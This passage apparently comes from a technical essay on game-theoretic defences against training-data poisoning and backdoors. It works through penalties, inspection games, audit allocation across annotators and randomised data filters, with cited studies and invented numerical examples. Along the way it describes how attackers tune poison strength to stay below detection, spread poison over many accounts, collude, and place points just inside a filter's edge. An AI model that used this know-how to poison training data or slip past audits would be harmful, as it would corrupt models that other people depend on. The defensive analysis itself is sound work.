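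When the attacker keeps the gain, detection and punishment affect the attacker's decision only through their product. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) obtains this result for people who fake information about themselves, and notes that combinations with the same product can still differ in overall welfare. The ceiling is one reason. A penalty of 380 at p = 0.05 and a penalty of 38 at p = 0.5 deter equally well, but if q is 0.05 in both cases, honest participants will accept only the second.

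Many attacks earn money gradually until someone stops them, and inspection games can model this. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games to arms control research in the 1960s. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyses an inspector who makes one surprise visit during a period and another visit at the end, when any violation is certain to be found. Suppose the period is a year and the surprise visit comes at the end of the first, second or third quarter, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation then lasts at most 11/6 quarters on average, whenever it starts. The violator will obey the rules if the sanction exceeds 11/6 of a quarter's gain, which is about 37 for a backdoor that earns 20 a quarter. Without the surprise visit, the backdoor could run all year and the sanction would have to exceed 80.

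### When the attacker could work honestly

So far the attacker's alternative has been to do nothing. An annotator who is considering a bribe can also do the job properly, so the attack must pay less than honest work:

(1 − p)G − pF − c ≤ (1 − q)R − qF − C

If p is greater than q, this gives

F ≥ ((1 − p)G − c − (1 − q)R + C)/(p − q)

At p = 0.5, the smallest deterrent penalty falls from 18 to about 3.3, because the attacker now has an honest income to lose. The denominator reflects a result in Polinsky and Shavell's survey that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence. People who obey the law may be fined anyway, so only the extra risk of a fine from breaking it deters them.

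Honest pay makes deterrence easier, but it does not lower the minimum detection probability, which is still about 0.11. At the ceiling of 150, honest work is worth nothing, so the attacker again compares the attack with zero. An outsider who cannot or will not do the job has no honest pay to lose, so the original condition applies.

The developer must also avoid counting pay twice. In these formulas, G includes any wage the attacker collects for poisoned work, because the developer withholds that wage if it detects the poisoning. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, instead assumes that a party collects its ordinary pay whether or not it lies, so the gain is only what the lie adds.

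### When stronger poison is easier to detect

An attacker also decides how much poison to send and how conspicuous to make it. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how a backdoor's success and its risk of detection both rise with the number of poisoned images. The trigger was a small patch in the image. Their detector examines the finished model. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it separates poisoned from clean models perfectly.

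| Image collection | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

An attacker can stay almost hidden and keep most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, but an equally hard-to-detect attack barely works on ImageNet. The scores measure how well the detector ranks models, so they are not values of p. The detector also does not identify who sent the poison.

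To include this choice in the model, let gain and detection both depend on the poison's strength s. The attacker picks the s that maximises (1 − p(s))G(s) − p(s)F − c. At the best intermediate strength,

(1 − p)G′ = p′(G + F)

where G′ and p′ are the rates at which gain and detection rise with strength. The left side is the benefit of slightly stronger poison, and the right side is the added risk of losing the gain and paying the penalty. A larger F therefore pushes the attacker towards weaker poison even if it does not stop the attack. Here is an invented example with c = 1:

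| Poison | Gain | Detection probability | Payoff if F = 0 | Payoff if F = 40 | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 244 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.3 | 13 | 1 | 43 |
| Strong | 30 | 0.7 | 8 | −20 | 11 |

The attacker sends medium poison when there is no penalty and switches to weak poison when the penalty is 40. Weak poison is the hardest attack to deter because the developer almost never catches it. Deterring it would take a penalty of 244, which is above the ceiling of 150. A developer who calculated the penalty for medium poison alone would expect 44 to end the attacks, but it would only make them weaker. That reduction may still be worthwhile. Economists call this effect marginal deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell describe it as giving people who will offend anyway a reason to do less harm.

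*Gaperon* (2025) analyses a similar choice by developers who might train a model on questions from the tests later used to rank it. More contamination raises both the score and the risk of exposure. The developer finds the most profitable level of contamination, then checks whether it beats not cheating. The check matters because a fixed cost, such as that of building the tools, can make an attack unprofitable even at its best strength.

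The defender can also vary p with the strength of the attack. In the equilibrium that Dritsoula and colleagues derive, the defender chooses its detection threshold at random, so that more rewarding attacks run a higher risk of detection. The attacker must be indifferent between the attacks it uses, so if it loses 100 when detected, an attack worth 30 must be 10 percentage points more likely to be detected than one worth 20. If detection instead depends on the amount faked in each place, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* finds that spreading the fake over several places can work better than concentrating it. A poisoner might likewise divide the poison among many accounts.

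### Which penalties are available

The formulas treat F as a number that the developer can choose, but each real penalty has its own limit.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Who bears it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded data | The developer | Any source, even an anonymous one | The attacker loses only the gain and the effort, so F = 0 |
| Lost payment | The developer or a hiring platform | Paid contributors | The money not yet paid |
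| Exclusion | The developer or platform | Holders of an account | The value of future access, or the cost of a new account if that is lower |
| Lost deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Participants who put one up | The size of the deposit |
| Damages or prosecution | A court, after a lawsuit or a criminal charge | A person or company that someone can identify | The quality of the proof and, for money, the offender's wealth |

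Discarding data deters the attacker in the first example only if the developer catches at least 95% of attacks. A developer can withhold pay more easily than collect a fine, but only pay owed for other work adds to F, because the wage for the poisoned job is already part of G. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for a market in training data, combines audit penalties with lower pay for contributions that look risky. Poisoning is unprofitable there if the expected audit penalty plus the reduction in pay is at least as large as the gain. The reduction doesn't require proof of guilt, so honest people with unusual data may also be paid less.

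Exclusion has a precedent in open-source software. In 2021 the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the whole University of Minnesota from contributing to the Linux kernel after researchers there had sent deliberately flawed patches as an experiment. A later review found that most of the university's earlier patches were sound. The ban was easy to impose because contributors used university addresses, but it also excluded people who had done nothing wrong. How much an attacker loses from a ban depends on how many rounds remain.

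Deposits work best when the offence is easy to prove. Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants lock up money to validate transactions, destroys part of a validator's deposit if the validator signs two contradictory messages. The signatures prove the offence, so q is close to zero and the ceiling is very high. Poisoned data seldom provides such proof, since a mislabelled example may be an honest mistake. *ECO/CPO-DAG* also relies on contradictions between reports, and considers parties that lie together. If k parties share one gain but each risks a full deposit, the deposit needed from each falls by a factor of k, but if they cover for one another, p falls and the deposit must rise.

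Legal action can impose the largest losses, but usually only on people whom the developer already knows. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging its model training, and sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The alleged sabotage involved code rather than training data. Polinsky and Shavell explain that lawsuits work well when the victim knows who caused the harm. Otherwise the state may have to investigate, and even then it often catches few offenders. They cite US arrest rates of about 14% for burglary and car theft and 17% for arson.

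A court or a contract can also penalise either the act of poisoning or the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell compare these approaches using the example of a faulty chemical tank that has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million penalty for using the tank deters the owner as much as a $10 million penalty after a spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. A developer who finds a backdoor before anyone has triggered it should therefore seek a penalty without waiting for damage.

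### Estimating the quantities

The developer knows R because it sets the pay. It can estimate C from the lowest wage at which people still accept the work. It can measure p and q with tests, but it has to guess G from outside.

Experiments like those of Sagduyu and colleagues measure how often an attack succeeds, which is only part of G. To express G in money, the developer must multiply the success rate by the value of a success, which may be a small bribe for one attacker and a strategic aim for another. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the same difficulty in nuclear inspections, where a single detection target can represent the incentives of one state but not those of several states that want different things.

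MacQueen and Wright (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, used public data to estimate similar quantities in the neighbouring field of malware detection. They took the attacker's gain and cost from official severity and difficulty scores for software flaws, and detection rates from a collection of more than 30,000 malicious files scanned by 86 antivirus tools. Only 3,515 of the files had labels that linked them to a known flaw. The tools' results were not independent, so multiplying their individual miss rates would have overstated the protection from using several at once. MacQueen and Wright also could not determine from the data how many points of difficulty offset one point of gain, so they varied that exchange rate and found that their randomised choice of tools still beat the alternatives. A developer can test an assumed penalty in the same way, by varying it and checking whether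 the chosen defence still performs best.

To measure p, a developer can have staff plant poison through ordinary accounts and count how often the checks find it and trace it to the right account. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the checks find and trace 10 of 20 planted attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the smallest penalty that deters the attacker in the example could be anywhere from 50 (at 27%) to 6 (at 73%). A real attacker who studies the checks will probably evade them more often than the staff do, so the test is more likely to overestimate p than to underestimate it.

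False accusations are even harder to measure because they should be rare. If the checks accuse none of 100 contributors known to be honest, q could still be as high as 3%. The ceiling would then be about 257, against 790 if q were 1%. The estimate also depends on which honest contributors are tested. MacQueen and Wright cite a test in which about a quarter of the antivirus tools tested flagged more than 70% of harmless files that had been obfuscated, or made hard to read. The checks could likewise wrongly accuse many honest contributors with unusual data, so the developer should estimate q separately for them. Avenhaus and Krieger add that a false alarm in an international inspection is too serious for the inspector simply to adopt a conventional error rate, as medical researchers do, and that the payoffs should include both sides' losses from it.

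The defender can also misjudge the attacker's attitude to risk. In *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) work through a cyberattack that costs €30,000, brings in €2 million if it succeeds and costs a further €500,000 if it fails. A risk-neutral attacker would give up once the defence stopped about 79% of attacks, but the risk-seeking attacker in their example gives up only at about 94%. When the defender does not know the attacker's payoffs, Ekin and colleagues use a range of possible values instead of a single estimate and calculate how likely an attack is under each defence.

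The inspection schedule described above avoids part of this problem. Its probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 do not depend on the gain or the sanction, and it remains an equilibrium strategy whether or not the violator is deterred. An inspector can therefore use it with only rough estimates of the payoffs, but still needs those estimates to judge whether the sanction is large enough to deter a violation.

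## Choosing who moves first, and what a penalty then changes

The deterrence condition treats the detection probability as given, but in practice the defender chooses how often to check, and checking costs money. If a heavier penalty deters attackers, the defender has less reason to keep checking, and the attackers may return. Whether they return depends largely on whether the defender can commit to a rate of checking before the attacker decides.

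### The vehicular-network game

In the vehicle game of Sagduyu and colleagues, the safety messages come from the VeReMi dataset and include position, speed and acceleration. In each vehicle it takes over, the attacker picks 10% of the harmless messages, overwrites their most informative features with extreme values from the malicious ones, and leaves the labels unchanged. The defence scores every message labelled harmless for signs of tampering, such as malicious messages among its nearest neighbours or near-identical copies in the same data, and uses the scores to decide which messages to relabel or remove.

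As the attacker took over more vehicles, the attack's success rate rose sharply without the defence but stayed low with it. Accuracy on ordinary messages was about the same either way. However, the defence runs on each vehicle before training, so an attacker who controls a vehicle's software as well as its data could probably switch it off.

The attacker and defender decide at the same time. As before, r_A is the attack's success rate without the defence, r_D is its success rate with the defence, and c_A and c_D are the costs of attacking and defending.

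| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | Defender: −r_D − c_D; attacker: r_D − c_A | Defender: −c_D; attacker: 0 |
| **Do not defend** | Defender: −r_A; attacker: r_A − c_A | Both: 0 |

The equilibrium falls into one of four regions, depending on the two costs. The last column uses invented success rates of 0.6 without the defence and 0.1 with it.

| Equilibrium | Condition | If r_A = 0.6 and r_D = 0.1 |
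|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | c_A ≤ r_D and c_D ≤ r_A − r_D | Attacking costs at most 0.1, defending at most 0.5 |
| Attack, no defence | c_A ≤ r_A and c_D ≥ r_A − r_D | Attacking costs at most 0.6, defending at least 0.5 |
| No attack, no defence | c_A ≥ r_A | Attacking costs at least 0.6 |
| Both sides randomise | r_D < c_A < r_A and c_D < r_A − r_D | Attacking costs between 0.1 and 0.6, defending less than 0.5 |

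Sagduyu and colleagues keep c_A fixed when they compare attacks of different sizes, although taking over forty vehicles presumably costs more than taking over one. The regions therefore show how the equilibrium depends on the costs, but not which region a real network is in.

Suppose attacking costs 0.2 and defending costs 0.1, which puts the game in the region where both sides randomise. If the attacker attacks, it gains a net 0.4 when the defender does not defend and loses a net 0.1 when the defender does. In equilibrium the attacker attacks with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the defender defends with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The attacker's average payoff is zero and the defender's is −0.12.

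### Adding a penalty

The game of Sagduyu and colleagues has no penalty for detection. An attacker who faces the defence loses only the cost of the attack and most of its chance of success. Suppose we add an expected penalty of 0.3 whenever an attack faces the defence, such as a fine of 0.6 that the defender imposes half the time. The attacker then loses 0.4 instead of 0.1 when it attacks against the defence.

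Let f be the expected penalty. The equilibrium probabilities are:

- attack: c_D / (r_A − r_D) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2
- defence: (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D + f) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5

The penalty cuts the defence rate from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the attack rate unchanged. The defender's payoff also stays at −0.12. Defending less often would raise it by 0.03, but more attacks now meet no defence, so the chance that an attack happens and succeeds rises from 0.04 to 0.07, and the extra harm cancels the gain.

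The attack rate stays the same because it depends on the defender's payoffs, which do not include a fine that the attacker pays to somebody else. Defending takes 0.1 from the defender's payoff and reduces the harm from an attack by 0.5, so it is worth doing only if attacks come at least a fifth of the time. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a similar critical crime rate, above which an inspector inspects with certainty.

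If the penalty is introduced while the defender is still defending 80% of the time, an attack loses 0.24 on average, so the attacker stops. The defender sees no attacks and stops spending on defence. Attacking an undefended system is profitable, so the attacks resume. The two sides are in balance again only when the defence rate is 50% and the attack rate is back at 20%.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for speeding drivers and the police. A higher fine leaves the equilibrium rate of speeding unchanged and reduces the rate at which the police enforce the limit. Tsebelis calls the opposite belief the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats an opponent as if it were the weather, even though the police, unlike the weather, respond to what drivers do. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox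 of the Inspection Game*, give a compact version of the result. If an inspection costs k, catching a criminal earns the inspector r, a crime gains g and the penalty is p, then the crime rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g/p, so the penalty affects only the inspection rate.

Tsebelis shows that rewards for obeying the law have the same weakness. In the original vehicle game, a bonus of 0.1 for not attacking would lower the defence rate from 0.8 to 0.6 and leave the attack rate at 0.2. The previous section showed that higher pay for honest participants can widen the range of acceptable penalties, but that calculation assumed a fixed rate of checking.

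The evidence from real crime is indirect. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This finding is consistent with the theorem, but also with a modest deterrent effect that could not be detected in the poor data available.

### When a penalty does reduce attacks

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, argued that the result holds in some games but not in others, depending on how the players are linked. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the defender has a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. It therefore does not apply to a defender who can adjust a filter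 by degrees.

A large enough increase in the penalty can move the game from one of the four regions to another. Suppose attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by only 0.05, so it is worthwhile even against the defence. The attacker then always attacks, the defender always defends, and the defender's payoff is −0.2. An expected penalty of just over 0.05 makes attacking a defended system unprofitable and moves the game into the region where both sides randomise. The attack rate falls from 1 to 0.2, and the defender's payoff rises to −0.12. Any further increase in the penalty reduces the defence rate without changing the attack rate or the defender's payoff.

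A penalty also works if it does not depend on the defender's own checks. For example, an outside researcher might expose the poison after the model's release, and a court might then fine the attacker. If the attacker expects to lose more than 0.4 from such penalties, attacking is not worthwhile even when nobody defends, and the game moves into the region with no attack and no defence.

Another way out is to give the penalty to the defender. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, use payoffs of this kind in a game about sensors, in which a detected intrusion is a gain for the defender as well as a loss for the attacker. If the vehicle defender receives the expected 0.3, defending against an attack yields −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.1, against −0.6 for not defending. The defence now pays for itself at a lower attack rate:

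c_D / (r_A − r_D + f) = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125

Attacks fall from 0.2 to 0.125, and the defender's payoff improves from −0.12 to −0.075. The defence rate stays at 0.5.

A defender who collects fines also profits from false accusations. If honest participants paid an average of 0.1 in mistaken fines each time the defence ran, those fines would cover the whole cost of running it. A deposit that goes to a third party on detection avoids this, but it also removes the effect on the attack rate.

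Tsebelis advises changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring. If running the vehicle defence took 0.05 off the defender's payoff instead of 0.1, the probability of attack would halve to 0.1, and the defender's overall payoff would rise to −0.06 with no penalty. In this game, a developer should choose a less burdensome defence over a larger fine.

Some researchers have questioned whether real players reach the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle around the equilibrium. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and a high penalty makes crime more likely to disappear. A penalty barely above the gain from crime also works well, so crime is most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. But when inspectors are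 extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty doesn't affect the outcome.

These results depend on the rule that people only copy one another, so a crime can never come back once nobody commits it. But new poisoners can appear at any time, so a developer should not expect a quiet period after a penalty to last.

The debate has not produced a single answer. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied to the critics with two more models, one with incomplete information and one with several strategies, and both gave the original result. *Does Punishment Matter?* revised the game using findings from British criminal justice and concluded that severe punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewarding law-abiding people. The models agree more than these conclusions suggest, since much of the deterrent effect is likely to disappear if the defender can freely reduce its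 checks once attacks fall.

### Committing before the attacker decides

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that the result fails when the party that sets the policy moves first. This objection is more useful to a developer, who can change the order of moves.

Suppose the defender publicly commits to defending with probability d, and the attacker believes it. With the penalty, an attack is worth 0.4 − 0.8d to the attacker on average. This is negative for any d above 0.5, so defending slightly more than half the time stops the attacks completely. The defender's only remaining loss comes from defending, and averages about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Without the penalty, an attack is worth 0.4 − 0.5d, so stopping the attacks requires defending just over 80% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.08.

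| Order of play and penalty | Defence rate | Attack rate | Chance of a successful attack | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both decide at once, no penalty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Both decide at once, attacker pays 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| Both decide at once, defender receives the 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.044 | −0.075 |
| Defender commits, no penalty | Just over 0.8 | 0 | 0 | About −0.08 |
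| Defender commits, attacker would pay 0.3 | Just over 0.5 | 0 | 0 | About −0.05 |

A defender who commits first defends about as often as in the simultaneous game, but the attacker reacts differently. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves this for a class of games in which the inspector prefers the other side to obey. The inspector commits to the same probability as before and earns more because the other side now obeys, while the other side's payoff does not change. In the vehicle game, defending half the time gives the defender −0.05 if no attack comes and −0.4 if one does. When both sides decide at once, the attacker attacks a fifth of the time, so the defender averages −0.12. When the defender commits first, the attacker does not attack, and the defender's payoff rises to about −0.05.

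The penalty now reduces the amount of checking needed to deter attacks. Who receives the fine no longer matters, because nobody pays it. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result for an organisation that commits to audit rates for many people at once. Their example is a US benefit programme that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets and cannot check every claim. They assume applicants respond in whichever stable way is worst for the organisation. Even so, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the organisation worse off.

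That guarantee depends on audits that always reveal a false report and never accuse an honest person. Das and colleagues assume such audits in their model, but defenders against poisoning rarely have them. If audits sometimes accuse honest contributors, the ceiling on penalties from the previous section still applies.

The probability has to be "just over half" because at exactly half the attacker is indifferent and might attack, but there is no smallest number above a half. Das and colleagues show that an exact best audit policy may not exist for this kind of reason. MacQueen and Wright point out that a tiny change in the defender's probabilities settles the attacker's choice with almost no loss to the defender.

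A tiny margin is enough only if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the defender commits to defending with probability 0.51, but attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.2. An attack is then worth 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.51 ≈ 0.09, so the attacker attacks every time. The defender's payoff falls to about −0.4, far worse than the −0.12 it gets when both sides decide at once. Committing to 0.65 would have deterred this attacker, and the defender would have lost only 0.065. Even defending all the time loses only 0.1, which is still better than not committing. A developer who is unsure about the attacker should therefore leave a generous margin.

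The defender would do better still if it could see an attack before deciding whether to defend. It would defend against every attack, the attacker would foresee this and not attack, and neither side would spend anything. But the defender usually has to spend resources on a check to find out whether an attack has happened. It can still fix the rule for checking and announce it in advance. The defender then leads, even though the poison always exists before any inspection, because the attacker chooses the poison after the rule is announced.

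### Dividing a few audits among many sources

A developer with several sources of data also has to decide which ones to check. Stackelberg security games model this problem. A defender has fewer guards or inspectors than targets, and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker sees these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes the patrols at Los Angeles airport and a system that assigns US air marshals to flights.

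Kim and colleagues propose to audit human feedback in the same way. The targets are the examples or annotators that an attacker might corrupt, and the defender commits to a randomised auditing policy with a limited budget. The policy would concentrate on examples that strongly influence the model and on annotators whose behaviour looks unusual. Auditors could compare annotators with one another, and relabel or discard doubtful answers. Weaker language models could do some of the checking cheaply, though they might miss subtle corruption. Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and they say the payoffs would be hard to estimate, because somebody would have to work out how much each corrupted example changes the model while annotators collude and the data drifts.

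A small invented example shows how the allocation works. An attacker can poison one of two data sources, which are worth 10 and 4 to it. The developer can audit one source in each round, and an audit always catches the poison, removes the gain and imposes a penalty F. If the developer audits a source worth v with probability a, poisoning it is worth

(1 − a)v − aF = v − a(v + F)

The developer wants to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. If one source were more attractive than the other, the developer could move some of its coverage there, so the best allocation makes the two equally attractive. With a penalty of 5, this means

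10 − 15a = 4 − 9(1 − a), so a = 15/24 = 0.625

| Penalty | Coverage of the source worth 10 | Coverage of the source worth 4 | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 10 | Just over 0.5 | Just over 0.286 | 0, from not attacking |

With a penalty of 5, the attacker still gains 0.625 from either source. The attacks stop once the penalty exceeds √(10 × 4) ≈ 6.3. With a penalty of 10, the developer needs a little over 0.786 of an audit per round to make both sources unprofitable, and can use the rest elsewhere. The developer also moves some coverage to the less valuable source when the penalty rises from 0 to 5, because it audits the more valuable source more often and the penalty therefore lowers the attacker's expected payoff more there.

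If an audit catches the poison only 70% of the time, a penalty of 10 no longer deters the attacker, who can gain about 0.7. With one audit per round, that penalty works only if the audit catches the poison at least 79% of the time. The example also ignores the developer's own losses. If the source worth 4 to the attacker trains a safety-critical part of the model, the developer may accept a higher payoff for the attacker to steer the attack towards the other source.

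*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the defender choose the penalty as well as the coverage. Its motivating example is hospitals that audit employees who look at patients' records. In the model, a higher penalty lowers the defender's payoff even if nobody breaks the rules, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. In the example above, such a defender would have no reason to raise the penalty far beyond 6.3 if it used the whole audit.

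Choosing the coverage and the penalty together makes the calculation harder. For a fixed penalty, the defender can find the best coverage by solving a linear programme, which computers can do quickly. But the defender's payoff can have several peaks as the penalty changes, so a search that only climbs from its starting point may miss the highest one. Blocki and colleagues give a method that runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the best solution as the user requires. They also model the option of not attacking by adding a dummy target that is worth nothing to either side. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who cannot all check every target. A developer would need this if, for example, only its medical staff could judge medical answers.

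### When the attacker can see the commitment

Commitment changes the attacker's behaviour only if the attacker knows about it. Annotators who work for months can estimate how often somebody rechecks their answers, but the estimate is noisy. If the true rate is 0.5, an annotator who has done 100 jobs could easily have seen only 45 rechecks. With the payoffs of the vehicle game and a penalty of 0.3, an attack looks unprofitable at a rate of 0.5 but worth 0.04 at 0.45. The developer should either publish the rate or check more often than the calculation requires.

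Blocki and colleagues favour publishing the audit rule, comparing it to a sound cipher, which stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. Kim and colleagues expect attackers to learn part of the rule anyway, and consider it cautious to assume they see all of it. A policy that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

Korzhyk and colleagues give this some theoretical support. In a broad class of security games, the best strategy for a defender to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides decide at once, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The proof assumes that an inspector who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, and that the attacker strikes only one target. When the attacker could strike several, the commitment and equilibrium strategies differed in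 a relatively large share of their simulated games. Colluding annotators, or one person with many accounts, could strike several targets, so the theoretical support is weakest in the cases that most worry Kim and colleagues.

A defender can publish its rule and still keep each decision secret. Lin and colleagues give an example with two routes to two targets and a single perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and a detected one is worth −1 and 1. If the attacker can see where the sensor is, it takes the other route, and the defender's payoff is −1. If the defender places the sensor at random and the attacker knows only the probabilities, each route is worth 1 to the attacker on average, so it uses both. The sensor catches one of the two intrusions, and the defender's payoff is 0. A developer should likewise announce how often it audits each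 source, but keep secret which source it will audit next until the data has arrived.

Korzhyk and colleagues identify another practical advantage of a visible commitment. The defender has to estimate the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker needs to know only the announced probabilities. In the simultaneous game, the attacker also has to understand the defender's payoffs to predict the defender's choice, which is a lot to expect of an outsider.

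### When the attacker can believe it

The main difficulty is that a defender who has stopped the attacks would save money by abandoning the checks. Tsebelis argues that police who enforce the law more often than the equilibrium requires would cut back as soon as people stopped breaking it. This is true of police who can change their minds. *Recursive Inspection Games* also states that the inspector must be able to commit, because otherwise it would not inspect people who always obey.

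Checks that deter every attack also look bad, because every accusation they produce is false. A manager who reviews the programme will see its cost and a list of wrongly accused contributors, but no genuine attackers. The cost of these false accusations belongs in c_D. If it raises the cost of each defence from 0.1 to 0.12, committing to defend just over half the time costs about 0.06 instead of 0.05, and the attack rate without commitment rises from 0.2 to 0.24.

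One remedy is to have a random device, rather than the defender, decide whether to inspect in each period. *Recursive Inspection Games* considers such a device, a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the other side can verify. A developer could publish the random draws after each round so that contributors can confirm that the promised share of audits took place. It could also pay an outside auditor in advance, so that it saves nothing by skipping a check. Neither measure guarantees that the auditor looks carefully, so the developer would still need to test the audits by planting poisoned data.

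Attackers should not be able to tell when the audits have run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections for a fixed number of periods. The other side obeys while any inspections remain, then breaks the rules whenever it wants. A developer who announces 100 audits a month and reports each one as it happens would tell attackers when to start. Announcing the probability that each contribution will be audited avoids this, provided the budget can cover a month in which chance selects more contributions than expected.

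A commitment can be simple. Das and colleagues compare fixed audit rates with a policy that adjusts them after seeing the pattern of reports. The flexible policy does no better when there are too many people for any one of them to affect the pattern and a further technical condition holds. A fixed rate is also easier for outsiders to verify, and it makes it harder for the defender to quietly reduce its checks after a month without attacks.

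## Setting a data filter against an attacker who adapts

An audit checks a few contributions closely, while a filter checks all of them with little effort, so the developer has to decide how strict to make the filter rather than how often to use it. An attacker who knows a fixed setting will make poison that only just passes. As with audits, the developer can choose the setting at random from several, publishing the probabilities but keeping the result secret. In experiments so far, the gain has been small.

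### Why no single setting is stable

Ou and Samavi study a filter that removes every point lying further than a chosen radius from the centre of its class. The attacker has N poisoned points and decides how far out to put each one. A point at distance r survives if the filter's radius is at least r, and it then does harm E(r), which grows with distance. At radius θ the defender also loses Γ(θ) because the filter removes honest data, and this cost grows as the radius shrinks. The defender's total loss, which is also the attacker's gain, is

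(sum of E(r) over the poisoned points that survive) + Γ(θ)

The attacker and the defender choose at the same time. The attacker cannot predict the filter's radius, and the defender cannot tell where the poison is in the mixed data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has 100 poisoned points and the filter has two settings, loose and strict. Each poisoned point that survives the filter does 2 units of harm at the loose radius and 1 at the strict radius. Discarding honest data adds 10 to the defender's loss with the loose filter and 40 with the strict one. The table shows the defender's total loss.

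| | All poison at the loose radius | All poison at the strict radius |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose filter** | 210 | 110 |
| **Strict filter** | 40 | 140 |

In every cell of the table, as in the earlier game of bold and subtle poison, one side would gain by switching, so the two sides keep switching in response to each other.

When the filter's radius can take any value in a range, the two sides adjust in small steps. The attacker puts every point exactly at the filter's edge, and the defender tightens the filter very slightly, which removes all the poison and almost no honest data. Both sides move inward until the poison does so little harm that removing it is not worth the honest data lost by tightening the filter again. The defender then stops filtering, and the attacker returns to the outer edge.

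In their abstract, Ou and Samavi say they prove that no equilibrium with a fixed filter exists, but in their proposition they claim only that one is "very unlikely to exist". Their proof leaves open the case where T_a, the radius inside which poison does no harm, equals T_d, the radius below which tightening the filter only hurts the defender. In that case, the defender can set the filter at that radius and the attacker has nothing to gain. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, a master's thesis that extends the work, Ou (2020) correctly states that a stable fixed threshold exists only when T_a = T_d. Ou and Samavi call this equality very uncommon, but in four of the ten cases the thesis solves, the best strategy is a single fixed threshold.

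The game also assumes that the poison does not move the centre from which the filter measures distance. Ou and Samavi justify this by arguing that the defender can use a robust estimate, such as a median, and that there is little poison. But their own experiment uses 20% poison, which is not a small share, and the attacks on estimated centres described earlier show that the assumption can fail badly.

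### Finding the best random mix

In equilibrium, every radius that the defender uses must be equally attractive to the attacker. For each such radius r,

E(r) × (probability that the filter is set at r or looser) = the same constant

If one radius were less attractive to the attacker than the others, the attacker would place no poison there. The defender could then loosen that setting a little and keep more honest data without drawing poison to it.

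In the example, a point at the strict radius always survives and does 1 unit of harm. A point at the loose radius does 2 units but survives only if the defender uses the loose filter. The two are equally attractive to the attacker when the defender randomly picks the loose filter half the time. The poison then does an average of 100 units of harm at either radius, and the loss of honest data adds an average of 25. The total of 125 is lower than the 140 from always using the strict filter.

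The poison does the same harm as it would against the strict filter alone, so the only benefit of randomising is the extra honest data that the loose filter keeps. A developer with plenty of spare honest data therefore has little reason to randomise. If the strict filter makes poison harmless, randomising may even hurt, because any chance of a looser setting gives the attacker an opportunity to do harm.

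Ou and Samavi's algorithm finds the radii as well as the probabilities:

1. The developer attacks its own model at various filter settings to estimate E and Γ, and decides how many radii to use.
2. For a starting set of radii, the algorithm calculates the probabilities that make them equally attractive.
3. It works out the total loss, which is N times the harm at the strictest radius plus the average cost of lost honest data.
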